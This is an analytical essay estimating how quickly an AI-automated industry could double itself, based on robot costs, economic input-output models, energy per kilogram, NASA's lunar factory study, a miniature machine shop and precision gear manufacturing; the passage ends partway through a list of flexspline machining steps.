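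Todd conceded that his hardware costs could be off by a factor of two. His guess that car maintenance costs up to 10 per cent of the price a year gives the 220 per cent as a yearly figure. If it is yearly, the error is nearly fourfold, and a $2,000 robot would cost about 58 cents an hour to own and maintain, instead of about 15 cents. That is far below a wage in a rich country, so there would still be demand for robots.

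The number of robots at work might stay low if they wear out quickly. Repairing a robot for a year would cost 220 per cent of its price, so in practice owners would replace it after about five and a half months. If factories make a billion robots a year and each lasts three years, the working population reaches 3 billion. With a life of five and a half months, it levels off at about 450 million, and all further production goes to replacing scrapped robots.

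The car comparison is probably too harsh, because engines and gearboxes wear out faster than electric motors. But robot makers have yet to show that their machines last. ETV Bharat lists reliability as a major hurdle for Optimus, which Tesla wants to work for long periods without frequent repairs. In one of the longest factory trials so far, at BMW, the Figure 02 humanoid, made by the American company Figure, ran for a little over 1,250 hours, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid robots in factories*, compared with about 26,000 hours in three years of round-the-clock work.

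## Counting value instead of weight

A 1.8-tonne car that sells for $40,000 costs about $22 a kilogram. Shulman told Patel that the better industrial robot arms cost around $50,000, which is $200 a kilogram if one weighs 250 kilograms. A 60-kilogram humanoid at $100,000, Todd's figure for today's price, costs about $1,700 a kilogram. Little of the difference comes from raw materials. Most of it pays for skilled labour, machine time and finely made parts, and in the humanoid's case for design costs spread over few robots.

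Unlike weight, price ranks the three products roughly by the work they took, so the more detailed estimates of an industrial explosion use money. Own-value time, the counterpart of own-mass time, is the cost of a factory divided by the value of the goods it produces, or the value it adds, per unit of time.

### One plant counted two ways

Suppose a car plant costs $5 billion to build and makes 500,000 cars a year, which sell for $40,000 each. Its sales are $20 billion a year, so they match that cost in 13 weeks. But the plant buys steel, seats, tyres and electronics from other companies. If those cost $15 billion a year, its value added is only $5 billion a year, so its own-value time is a year.

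The 13-week figure compares the value added by the whole supply chain with the cost of only its last factory. If the suppliers, all the way back to the mines, also own a dollar of plant for every dollar of value they add in a year, they own $15 billion of plant. The whole chain then owns $20 billion of plant and sells $20 billion of cars a year, so it again takes one year to sell cars worth as much as the plant. If the suppliers needed two dollars of plant for each dollar of value added, the chain would own $35 billion of plant and take 21 months. The final factory's value added is therefore a reasonable guide to the whole chain if the suppliers need about as much plant per dollar of value added as the final factory does.

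A quarter of sales is at the low end for value added. *A Primer on Factory Economics for Startups* (Hsu, 2026), a guide from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts direct materials at 30 to 70 per cent of the cost of a unit made at scale. If the car plant spent 70 per cent of its sales on materials and parts, its own-value time would be ten months. At 30 per cent it would be about four months, but a plant that bought so few of its materials and parts would cost far more than $5 billion.

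Prices also reflect things unrelated to production. If the same plant put a luxury badge on the same cars and sold them for $80,000, its own-value time would fall sharply, though it would be no better at making factories.

### American manufacturing as one plant

Davidson and Hadshar, in their note for Forethought, do the same calculation for all of US manufacturing. They give its 2022 value added as $2.6 billion and its physical capital as $5.4 billion, but the units should be trillions, since $5.4 billion is about the cost of the single plant above. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series gives manufacturing value added of $2.68 trillion for that year. Davidson and Hadshar's capital figure also comes from the Bureau's data, and any mistake in it would carry through to the result. Dividing $5.4 trillion by $2.68 trillion gives an own-value time of two years,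 or a doubling time of 1.4 years with instant reinvestment.

The summary table also inverts the formula for doubling time. It divides value added by capital, when it should divide capital by value added. For a $1 billion factory that adds $0.5 billion of value a year, the table's formula gives one half, which is the growth per year. The worked example correctly gives a doubling time of two years.

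The two-year figure leaves out wear. According to Binder's Part 1, equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and structures lose 2 to 4 per cent. An even mix of the two would lose about 9 per cent, or $490 billion, a year. Replacing that lost value would lengthen the own-value time to about two and a half years.

Wages matter more. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' accounts, value added consists of employees' pay, taxes less subsidies, and the surplus left to owners (*Real Value Added by Industry*). Manufacturing wages and salaries came to $1.02 trillion in 2022, or 38 per cent of value added (*Wages and salaries*). If machines did the same work for nothing, all of that money could go into new plant and the own-value time would stay at two years. If robots and computers cost as much as the workers had, only $1.66 trillion would be left, and the own-value time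 would be about three and a quarter years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), Binder estimates that they would cost about 8 per cent of a current wage, which would add less than a month to the two years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of machine labour. They then assume that better management by AI would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from two years to "1 year or less". Binder's Part 3 is more cautious about management. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from its inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, a gain of perhaps 15 to 20 per cent, because the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement errors. In his model, staffing every plant day and night raises the growth rate by about 40 per cent. Together, the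 two gains would cut the doubling time from two years to about 15 months, or ten months with instant reinvestment. These more cautious assumptions therefore still give a doubling time of about a year, but with little margin.

The note gives two estimates of the first doubling times. The main text puts them "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade", while the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The longer estimate doesn't follow from the arguments just before it, such as the fact that existing factories could switch to making robots, because those are reasons for a shorter time. It may be a more cautious overall judgement. Anyone who cites the note for a one-year doubling time should mention both estimates.

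Actual reinvestment is far lower. Manufacturers spent $314 billion on structures and equipment in 2022, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 ACES Summary*. That is about 12 per cent of their value added and 6 per cent of their capital, less than the rough allowance for wear above. Manufacturing value added, adjusted for inflation, rose only about 5 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis.

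### Paying off a factory in one year

We can also use prices to estimate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that work as well as people and cost $100,000 each. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. They assume a robot would do six times as much work, because it would run day and night and match the better workers. It would then earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months.

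But $100,000 covers only a small part of the factory that made the robot. A company that expects to use a plant for ten years charges about a tenth of its cost to each year's output. An industry that doubles in a year needs a new plant for the new year's output, and can't spread the cost over the next nine years. Shulman made this point to Patel, and Davidson and Hadshar express it as a multiplier, which is the number of years over which companies now write off a plant divided by the doubling time. If companies now write off a plant over ten years and industry doubles in one, the cost of each robot has to include ten times as much for the plant.

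How much this lengthens the payback depends on how much of the robot's price pays for plant. Let c be that share, and T the payback time in years. The robot has to earn its price with the plant part scaled up, so in thousands of dollars

240 × T = 100 × [(1 − c) + c × 10/T].

| Share of the robot's price that pays for plant | Payback time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 20% | 13 months |
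| 50% | 19 months |
| All of it | 24 months |

Davidson and Hadshar don't state a share, but their answer of one to two years fits any share of about 16 per cent or more. The share should include the suppliers' plants, since the price of a bought motor already includes a charge for the factory that made it. Davidson and Hadshar then bring their estimate back to about a year by assuming that half the current cost of building a robot pays for human thinking, which AI would supply.

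A factor of ten is probably too high, because it treats the plant as worthless after its first year. In an economy that doubles every year, a plant has to earn about 69 per cent of its cost a year to keep up with growth, plus enough to cover wear. If wear is 10 per cent, the total is 79 per cent. At today's real interest rate, which Binder puts at about 5 per cent, the same plant has to earn 15 per cent. The cost of using it therefore rises about fivefold, which would shorten the longer times in the table.

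Shulman thought that larger scale, better design and eliminating most wages would cut costs by a factor of ten or more, enough to offset the correction and bring the robot doubling time below a year. This is his judgement, and the savings would have to reach the factories as well as the robots. If $10,000 of a $50,000 robot's cost pays for plant, ten times the plant cost is $100,000. Even if every other cost fell by nine-tenths, the plant cost would then have to fall by more than half to bring the robot back to $50,000.

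A deeper weakness of the payback method is that it values a robot's work at a human wage, and wages would change once robots outnumbered workers. Shulman told Patel that the financial and physical returns would diverge, and he used the payback time only as a first step towards estimating the physical return. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than their manufacturing estimate. The manufacturing estimate already sets the whole cost of the plant against a single year's output, so applying the amortisation correction to it would count the plant twice.

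### Every industry at once

Binder's estimate uses government input-output tables, so it doesn't depend on any one plant or sector. Binder says the latest full US set, for 2017, covers 402 industries. Part 1 uses the 398 that the tables track both as industries and as products. Companion data show what equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder adds public roads, water systems and power utilities, which raises total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

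The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it put all its output back into production. In a made-up example with two industries, making $1 of materials a year takes $2 worth of machines, while making $1 of machines a year takes $1 worth of machines and uses up 50 cents of materials. To make $1 of new machines a year, the economy therefore needs $1 of machines in the machine shop and another $1 in the plant that supplies the materials. This $2 stock grows by 50 per cent a year, or 40 per cent if a tenth of the machines wear out each year. At 40 per cent, it doubles in 1.7 years.

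With 398 industries the sum becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where x is the list of outputs, A holds the materials and services each industry uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, K the equipment each industry has to own, and g the growth rate. A computer finds the one growth rate at which every industry can expand in step, along with the mix of industries that achieves it.

This removes much of the difficulty with weight, because the growth rate doesn't depend on the choice of unit. If the price of materials in the two-industry example doubled while nothing physical changed, $1 of machines would use $1 of materials instead of 50 cents. But $1 of materials would now need only $1 of machines, so the total would still be $2 and the growth rate would stay the same. Measuring materials in tonnes would also give the same growth rate. The hours of grinding that go into a machine tool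 count, whatever the tool weighs, because the tool industry has to own the grinders.

The method only partly answers the objection to weight, because each industry in the tables is an average. Binder has equipment data for only about 70 broad groups, and every industry in a group is assigned the same amount of equipment per dollar of sales. A precision spindle and a rough casting from the same group would therefore appear to need the same equipment per dollar. So within a group, the result still depends on today's prices being a fair measure of the work involved.

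The table gives doubling times worked out from the growth rates in Part 1, in months. Each row adds to the one above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants staffed day and night | Every plant runs every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing at their cost | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Time to install equipment and buildings | 18 | 14 | 9 |
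| Some output consumed | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The fourth row is the basis for Binder's claim that the economy would double in well under two years even with construction delays. It assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The last row uses a standard economic rule for dividing income between consumption and investment. At today's working hours, the economy then takes twice as long to double, or three years.

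In his August article, Binder wrote that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate. The figures in Part 1 don't support that. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 with plants running as they do now, and from 0.9 to 1.5 with day-and-night staffing. Robots and data centres make up about 2 per cent of output in his fastest-growing economy, so at ten times the cost they would take up a substantial share. Growth would still be many times faster than today's.

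The central figures assume a $30,000 robot and rely on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. The plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000, and the tenfold test covers only part of it. Binder conceded to a reader of Part 1 that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth substantially, though he expected those costs to fall quickly. He also says he wrote the technical appendices with heavy help from an AI model and that they are less polished than the main text.

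Other countries give similar results. If labour were free, the capital doubling time would be 1.8 years in Germany and one year in France, though the data are coarser. The average growth rate across 16 countries, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom because Binder distrusts their data, implies 1.3 years. The designer of the self-copying machine shop commented under Part 3 that his own, much cruder analysis also gave a capital doubling time of about a year for a shop staffed by people.

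These are the rates of an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery is about 1 per cent of US output now and would be 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from about 5 per cent to nearly 20. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026), Binder models the start as an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, while the old economy adds a fixed share s of its output each year. If the automated sector grows at rate g and needs v dollars of plant per dollar of yearly output, it matches the old economy's output, and so doubles the total, after

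t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × v/s).

Suppose g is 0.59 a year, the rate behind the 14 months in the table, and v is 2. The first doubling then takes 3.3 years if the old economy invests a fifth of its output in the new sector, and two years if it invests half. Later doublings would approach 14 months. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, partly because the machine tools needed to start are in short supply.

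The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes a more general objection to models by Davidson and others. Growth can continue at a constant rate only if output rises in proportion to capital. If output rises even slightly less, growth eventually slows. Binder's fixed recipes assume that twice the plant and materials make exactly twice the goods. The objection is correct about the long run, but a small departure from proportionality would take a long time to matter. If output rose with the 0.9th power of capital, output per unit of capital would be only 19 per cent lower after three doublings of capital, and would halve after ten. With the 0.7th power, it would be 46 per cent lower after three, which would stretch a one-year doubling time to nearly two years.

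### Limits of today's prices

Own-value time can change with prices, even if the factory stays the same. Binder expects investors in the early years to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. If $3 billion of the hypothetical car plant is machinery and its price doubles, the plant costs $8 billion and its own-value time goes from 12 months to 19. Later, when machines make nearly everything, goods would become very cheap, and the dollar value of output might fall even as the number of factories grew. Binder therefore measures growth in physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP.

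The wages included in today's prices also distort comparisons between goods. Suppose a crane and a transformer both cost $1 million now, and wages make up 80 per cent of the crane's cost and 20 per cent of the transformer's. If labour became free and nothing else changed, the crane would cost $200,000 and the transformer $800,000. A factory full of cranes would then be much easier to copy than one full of transformers, even if the two cost the same today. A simple ratio of capital to value added misses this difference, but Binder's method accounts for it between industries because it counts each industry's labour and equipment separately.

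Companies chose their present methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low, so they bought durable machines that save labour. In Part 3, Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if companies chose methods to suit cheap robots and very high interest rates. He removes the offices and services that exist only for human staff, shortens the life of equipment, and lets industries use more labour and less machinery, in some cases by returning to older methods. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers needs less equipment per tonne of steel than a 2017 mill with five. By his calculation, the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. With all these changes, his central estimate is that the economy could double every four to eight months.

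That figure is much less certain than the one-year estimate. Binder is most confident about removing the offices, but that alone shortens the doubling time only to about nine months. He warns readers not to take the numbers for replacing machines with labour too seriously, because they extrapolate from small changes in wages to a near-total collapse in the price of labour. The model also allows 1947 methods without counting the cost of finding people or AI systems that know how to use them.

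An industry's share of cost is also a poor guide to how fast it can expand. A reader of Part 1 suggested that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the capital required, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. The reader answered that this depends on whether massive spending can overcome those lead times in a very complex industry, and that the bottleneck might appear after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder said he was sceptical but had not investigated it in detail, and that the bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the larger sectors in his tables.

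## Energy, machine speed and the whole supply chain

Binder's tables cover every industry, but they measure plant in dollars. An engineer could instead start from how much energy goes into a kilogram of equipment, how fast machines shape metal, and how many factories the metal passes through before it becomes a machine. These physical estimates are rougher than the economic ones. Most come from designs for factories in space, where nobody could order parts from a supplier.

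### Energy and power

A reader who commented under the forum version of Forethought's note proposed a simple formula. Let e be the energy it takes to make a kilogram of equipment, counting everything from the ore onwards, and let p be the power that a kilogram of equipment uses. Then

T = e / p.

The commenter estimates that, with current technology, equipment takes about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram to make and uses 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. A watt is a joule per second, so at 10 watts a kilogram of equipment takes 10 million seconds, or 116 days, to use as much energy as went into making it. At 1 watt it takes 3.2 years. The commenter described the result as several months to a year, which requires more than about 3 watts per kilogram. With instant reinvestment, the doubling time across the full range is 80 days to 2.2 years.

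The formula is true by definition for any set of machines, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on its two averages. The power must be averaged over all hours, including those when the machine is off. An excavator that works one hour in ten therefore has a T ten times as long as one that never stops. The commenter assumed almost no idle time, reasoning that an AI running the whole system could match each smelter exactly to the ore arriving from the mine, whereas today's excavators are parked most of the time. The commenter also assumed that nearly all output goes back into growth, and thought a superintelligent AI could easily meet both conditions.

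Machines that use power also need other machines to generate it. If a power station supplies q watts for each kilogram of its own weight, and takes about as much energy per kilogram to build as other equipment does, the formula becomes

T = e × (1/p + 1/q).

If q equals p, T doubles, to between 231 days and 6.3 years. The commenter noted that this doesn't change the order of magnitude, which is true, but it does determine whether most of the range lies above or below a year. The commenter also suggested using solar panels to estimate T quickly. A panel takes a time e/q to generate the energy that went into making it, so if the rest of industry is similar, T is about twice that. The commenter gave a figure of around a year but didn't make clear whether that was before or after the doubling.

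Lighter power stations would add less to T. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) cites designs for large nuclear power stations in space that weigh less than 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At 50 watts per kilogram, they would add only 23 days to T, but these are only designs. The paper also lists a flexible solar panel that weighs 2.8 kilograms per square metre and gives 175 watts per square metre in full sun, or 62 watts per kilogram. Nights and clouds might cut the average on Earth to a sixth of that, about 10 watts per kilogram, which would add 116 days.

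Whether to count the building matters much less when a car plant is measured by energy instead of weight. Concrete takes roughly 1 MJ per kilogram to make, a hundredth of the commenter's figure for equipment. On the earlier assumptions for Fremont, the building is nine-tenths of the plant's weight, so including it made the own-mass time ten times longer. It would add only about 9 per cent to the energy needed to copy the plant.

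The same formula gives a reason to doubt comparisons with insects and bacteria, which *AI 2027* used for its fastest doubling times. The commenter argued that most living things copy themselves quickly because they eat materials that other organisms have already made, so they need around 1 MJ per kilogram. A 10-watt machine that needed so little energy would have a T of just over a day. Industry has to start from rock, and the commenter thought that breaking the chemical bonds in rock would keep its energy needs near 100 MJ per kilogram.

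Another participant pointed out that plants such as duckweed make their own food from sunlight and still copy themselves within days. The commenter replied that duckweed takes in carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts, which need little purifying, and has almost no stem or root to maintain. This seems a good answer for steel machines, though it would not rule out fast growth for machines built mostly from carbon.

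### Where the figures come from

When asked for sources, the commenter named three studies of factories that copy themselves in space. One was of the NASA lunar factory, designed in the summer of 1980 and described in detail in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). Another was Shubov's paper. Neither gives the average energy or power per kilogram for the whole factory, but we can work out rough values from the totals.

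The NASA factory weighs 100 tonnes, uses 1.7 megawatts and makes 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year. That is 17 watts per kilogram of factory, above the commenter's range, and about 540 MJ per kilogram produced, more than five times the commenter's figure. The study's power estimates range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, so the energy could be from 150 to 3,600 MJ per kilogram produced.

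Much of the difference probably comes from using lunar soil. Processing it chemically takes at least four-fifths of the factory's power, and Shubov puts its iron oxide content at only 6 to 10 per cent, much poorer than the iron ore mined on Earth. The lower figure of 100 MJ is reasonable for Earth, since Shubov gives 80 MJ per kilogram for making aluminium by a basic method, before it is shaped into parts. But the 100 MJ figure is the commenter's judgement, not a result from the NASA study.

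Shubov's totals fit the power figure better. In one stage of his plan, a colony of about a trillion tons has power stations producing 5 to 10 million gigawatts, or 5 to 10 watts per kilogram. In the final stage, the figure is about 300 watts per kilogram. These are round numbers in a sketch of the distant future, so their agreement with the commenter's range is weak evidence. Shubov doesn't calculate a doubling time. He says only that a factory that doubled in under a year could become a large colony within two decades.

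The NASA team chose its factory's often-quoted one-year copying time in advance. Freitas and Gilbreath call it a "strawman", meaning a placeholder to design around, and explain that the 100 tonnes was a trial value based partly on what NASA might be able to land on the Moon. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the 1.7 megawatts followed from these two assumptions. Calculating T from the factory's weight and output would therefore only give back the year the team assumed.

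### Adding the stages

However, the team tested its assumption by estimating how heavy each part of the factory would have to be to support 100 tonnes of output a year. These weights show how much each part adds to the total for the whole supply chain.

Earlier, the own-mass time of a group of plants was the sum of each plant's T multiplied by its goods' share of the finished factory. The same sum works when material passes through several plants in turn, except that the shares no longer add up to one. If w₁ is the weight that the first stage handles for each tonne of finished factory, and T₁ is the time that stage takes to handle its own weight, then

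T = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + …

A mine that digs five tonnes of ore for each tonne of finished machine has a w of five. The steel counts again at the mill, the parts maker and the assembly plant, because each needs its own machinery to handle it. Running the stages at the same time doesn't remove any of these terms from T, because T here measures how much plant the chain needs, not how long a piece of steel spends in it.

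Each term also equals the weight of a stage's plant divided by the factory's final output per working year, so a 10-tonne subsystem adds a tenth of a working year in a factory that makes 100 tonnes per working year. The table shows this calculation for the NASA design.

| Part of the lunar factory | Weight (tonnes) | Working days added to T |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing of soil | 15 to 76 | 56 to 279 |
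| Making parts | 0.1 to 20 | less than 1 to 74 |
| Assembling parts | 0.1 to 1.2 | less than 1 to 4 |
| Solar panels and their supports | 22 | 80 |
| Robots that lay the floor | 12 | 44 |
| Mining robots | 4 | 16 |
| Other robots, vehicles, storage, computer and navigation | 9 | 34 |
| Total | 63 to 146 | 230 to 531 |

The estimated weights give a copying time of 0.6 to 1.5 working years, which is consistent with the assumed year. But the growth table counts a working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is dark about half the time. On that basis, the copying time T is 15 to 35 months. Freitas and Gilbreath warn that the component figures are crude estimates.

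Making and assembling parts, the work most like a car plant's, adds at most 79 of the 531 days in the heaviest version and less than a day in the lightest. Extracting materials, generating power and laying the floor take up most of the time. If Earth's industry were similar, the few weeks a car plant takes to make its own weight in cars would be a poor guide to how fast the whole supply chain could copy itself, even if that figure were exactly right.

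The commenter left out electronics because they are such a small share of the weight, but the calculation depends on the weight of the plant that makes them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts the lunar factory's chip-making plant at about 7 tonnes, which would add 26 days.

The study also compares two ways factories could multiply over ten working years, the first of which is spent on setup. If each factory builds its own replica without help, there are 512 factories at the end. If all the factories work together and each new part starts work early, there are 12,367. The doubling times in the two cases differ by only about 30 per cent, but over the decade that leads to a 24-fold difference in the number of factories.

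Shubov estimates the "own mass production time" of ordinary industrial machines, meaning how long each takes to make its own weight in goods. A 25-ton machine that makes thin steel pipe 8 millimetres across takes two days, working 20 hours a day, so the pipe has to leave it at nearly 2 metres per second. A machine that rolls steel plate also takes two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days, with lighter nuts taking longer. Shubov guesses that a piece of metal passes through about five machines and robotic assemblers, which together take 12 to 20 days.

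Shubov's total covers only shaping and assembly, not mines, smelters or power stations. It also depends on using the right machine for each part. He expects to 3D-print a few unusual parts, and gives the weights and speeds of some metal printers. If they print steel, a 97-kilogram desktop model takes 32 days to print its own weight, while a more precise 600-kilogram model takes between 1.7 and 8.7 years. A factory that printed most of its parts would therefore copy itself far more slowly than one with a full set of rolling mills and presses.

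### A machine shop that works faster because it is small

The five-week estimate in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* depends on machine speed. By the earlier method, which treats most of a machine's price as labour, one machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in an ordinary machine shop. The designer asked a professional machinist, who agreed. In the comments, the designer says the full-size shop weighs 6,250 kilograms and occupies 125 cubic metres. At 2,000 working hours a year, the machinist would spend about 19 minutes on each kilogram. The earlier example, which used a made-up machine price of $50 a kilogram, came to almost an hour per kilogram.

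The designer then shrinks every dimension fivefold, which makes the shop 125 times lighter, at 50 kilograms. He assumes that cutting tools still move through the metal at the same speed. The shaving is a fifth as wide and a fifth as thick, so the tool removes 25 times less metal per second, but there is 125 times less metal to remove, so the small machine finishes its part in a fifth of the time. Its lathe has to spin five times as fast to keep the same cutting speed on a bar a fifth as thick.

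The robot also works day and night, which the designer counts as a fourfold gain, but he assumes it is clumsier than a person and takes twice as long. The copying time is then

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks.

The designer admits that some things don't shrink well. Small machines need proportionally larger electric motors, and a small oven loses heat faster. But he applies the fivefold gain to all of the machinist's time, only part of which is spent cutting. A small robot arm has less distance to move, but checking a measurement or working out why a part doesn't fit takes as long at any size. If half the year's work is like this, the copying time becomes about 16 weeks.

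The survey in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests a smaller gain from shrinking the shop. In the survey, copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of a machine's weight, whereas the designer's rule amounts to the cube root. The fourth root would make the small shop 3.3 times faster instead of five times, with a copying time of nearly eight weeks. The trend is weak evidence, since it includes the lunar factory, whose one-year copying time is an assumption. It also includes an interstellar probe that weighs only about four times as much as that factory but takes 54 years to copy itself.

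One reader of the essay objected that the tools used to drill and mill steel wear out and are a major cost. The designer replied that shops now use tools made of carbide, a very hard material, but that his would use older hardened steel tools, which it could sharpen and harden again by itself. But carbide cuts steel perhaps three times as fast. If the machinist's year assumes carbide and half of it is cutting, changing to steel tools would double the copying time to about ten weeks. Another reader argued that industry dropped such methods because they were worse, so going back to them would slow copying. An older proposal in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* would also slow copying, because it combines a lathe, a milling machine and a drill in one machine. This saves weight, but only one of the three can work at a time.

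The motors are another example. Their cores are stacks of thin steel plates, and a reader said that the shop would have to mill out every plate. The designer agreed that this would be madness and pointed to the shop's small rolling mill, which can make the sheet. The shop would still have to cut the plates from the sheet, which industry does with fast presses. The designer had already warned that his estimate would be too short if he had left out any specialised machines that save a lot of labour.

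A reader who had worked in manufacturing said that his company had spent more than ten years trying to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran unattended for six hours or more, but some needed frequent attention, and people still had to change worn tools and clear tangled shavings. This seems to be an objection to building the shop now rather than to its speed, because the argument assumes AI that can do this work.

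The power supply is a more serious omission. The shop uses 3 kilowatts continuously, or 60 watts per kilogram, six times the top of the commenter's range. Over five weeks that comes to about 180 MJ per kilogram. Running the shop on solar panels that average 10 watts per kilogram would take 300 kilograms of panels, six times the weight of the shop. If a kilogram of panel takes as much energy to make as a kilogram of machine, copying the shop and its panels together takes about 35 weeks instead of five. The designer would use wind power. He thought one giant turbine should serve many shops, because he believed a turbine's output grew with the fifth power of its height. A reader corrected the exponent to about 2.4. If a turbine's weight grows with the cube of its height, a bigger one gives less power per kilogram.

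The steel mill can't shrink with the shop either. Small batches of molten steel cool too quickly, so the designer guesses that a mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time. A mill doing this five times a day could supply about 15,000 shops. It would be a full-size plant with the usual copying time, so the fivefold gain would apply only to the machining stage.

The designer expects a thousand shops after one year and a billion after three. A billion shops would need about a million tonnes of electronics and other supplies they can't make themselves, so the outside factories that supply them would also have to double every five weeks.

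### The world's stock of buildings and machines

One forum reader credits Hanson with the claim that a machine shop can produce its own weight in equipment in a month or two, and asks why the economy doesn't grow that fast. Part of the answer is the weight of everything people have built, which the commenter on Forethought's note puts at 1.1 trillion tonnes. The world makes roughly 4 billion tonnes of cement a year, and cement is about a seventh of the weight of concrete, so concrete production alone comes to nearly 30 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, it takes about 37 years to produce the weight of the existing stock. The stock grows more slowly than this suggests, because some of the new concrete replaces old buildings and roads.

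The 37-year figure is calculated like Fremont's 32 weeks, but it covers very different things. Most of the 1.1 trillion tonnes is in homes, offices, roads and dams, which don't make anything, while Fremont's figure leaves out the factory's suppliers. A fair estimate for an industry that copied itself would count every plant in the supply chain but leave out structures such as homes.

The energy formula allows a rough guess at how long industry would take to copy itself. Assume that the world's industrial equipment weighs 5 billion tonnes, about 600 kilograms per person, and that the factory buildings, mines and other structures around it weigh 100 billion tonnes. At 100 MJ per kilogram for equipment and 1 MJ for structures, copying all of it would take 600 exajoules (billions of billions of joules). Industry uses roughly 200 exajoules a year, a third of the world's energy, so it could do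 this in three years if it made nothing else. With half as much equipment it would take under two years, and with twice as much, five and a half. Binder's 14-month doubling time corresponds to a T of 1.7 years, which is at the short end of this range.

On these guesses, what people choose to make accounts for most of the gap between 37 years and three. People want houses, roads and consumer goods, and an industry that copied itself would have to stop making most of them or grow large enough to make both these goods and a copy of itself. The remaining three years have more to do with how intensively the equipment is used. Industry's 200 exajoules a year, spread over 5 billion tonnes, is 1.3 watts per kilogram, near the bottom of the commenter's range. To bring T down to a year, the average would have to rise to nearly 4 watts per kilogram. Running machines at night and on weekends could provide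 some of the speedup. The rest would have to come from machines that are lighter or use less energy for the same work.

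## Precision components: the parts that weigh little and take long to make

The figure of 100 MJ per kilogram for industrial equipment is an average, so it applies the same energy per kilogram to an excavator bucket, which is welded plate, and to the gearbox in a robot's finger. Laifual's *Product Collections* (2026), a Chinese gear maker's catalogue, lists a gearbox 13 millimetres across that weighs 7.86 grams. A pair of robot hands with 100 of these would contain less than 800 grams of gearbox, but a factory would have to cut, harden and finish the parts of all 100.

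Most of a machine's weight is plate, beams and castings, which mills and presses make quickly. The rest includes gearboxes, bearings, chips, encoders (sensors that measure the angle of a joint) and the screws that convert a motor's rotation into straight-line motion. These parts need slow, exact processes, and a robot can't work without them. An industry that could double its steel frames every few weeks would still have to wait for these parts.

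Robots need more precision than most machines because small errors grow along a limb. The gearbox between a motor and a joint, called a reducer, turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong motion. An ordinary reducer has a small gap between its gear teeth, so the joint can wobble while the motor stands still. If the gap lets a hip turn by a sixth of a degree, a hand one metre away moves by about 3 millimetres. Coral Capital's *If The US Wants Robots, They Need Japan* (2026) argues that software can't efficiently correct for this, because constant corrections would use too much computing power and battery life. Coral Capital is a Tokyo venture capital firm making a case for Japanese suppliers, so it has some reason to stress the difficulty.

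McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* says makers can add capacity for electronics quickly, but strain wave gears, the compact reducers in many robot joints, need dedicated tooling, measuring equipment and long testing before customers accept them. It says planetary roller screws, which move a robot's limbs by pushing, are an even greater supply risk because few companies make them and there are few substitutes.

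### Making a gear and a screw

A strain wave gear has three parts, according to Harmonic Drive's *Basics of Strain Wave Gears*. The wave generator is an oval cam inside a thin ball bearing. The flexspline is a thin steel cup with teeth around the outside of its rim, and the circular spline is a rigid ring with teeth on the inside. The motor turns the cam, which bends the cup into an oval, so that its teeth meet the ring's at two opposite places. The cup usually has two fewer teeth than the ring. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, each turn of the motor turns the cup two teeth in the opposite direction, or a hundredth of a turn, so the joint turns 100 times more slowly than the motor.

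The cup is difficult to make because it has to be thin enough to bend and accurate enough to mesh. EMAG's *Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers*, by a German maker of machine tools, describes the process:

1. A lathe cuts the rough shape from a steel blank.
2. A furnace hardens and tempers the steel. Liquid nitrogen then chills it, and a second, cooler tempering follows.
3. A lathe finishes the hardened surfaces, and a hot oil bath relieves the stresses in the metal.
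4. A honing tool smooths the inside of the cup with fine abrasive, because the next machine will grip it there.
5. A hobbing machine cuts the teeth with a rotating carbide cutter.
6. Further machines remove the burrs and clean the part.

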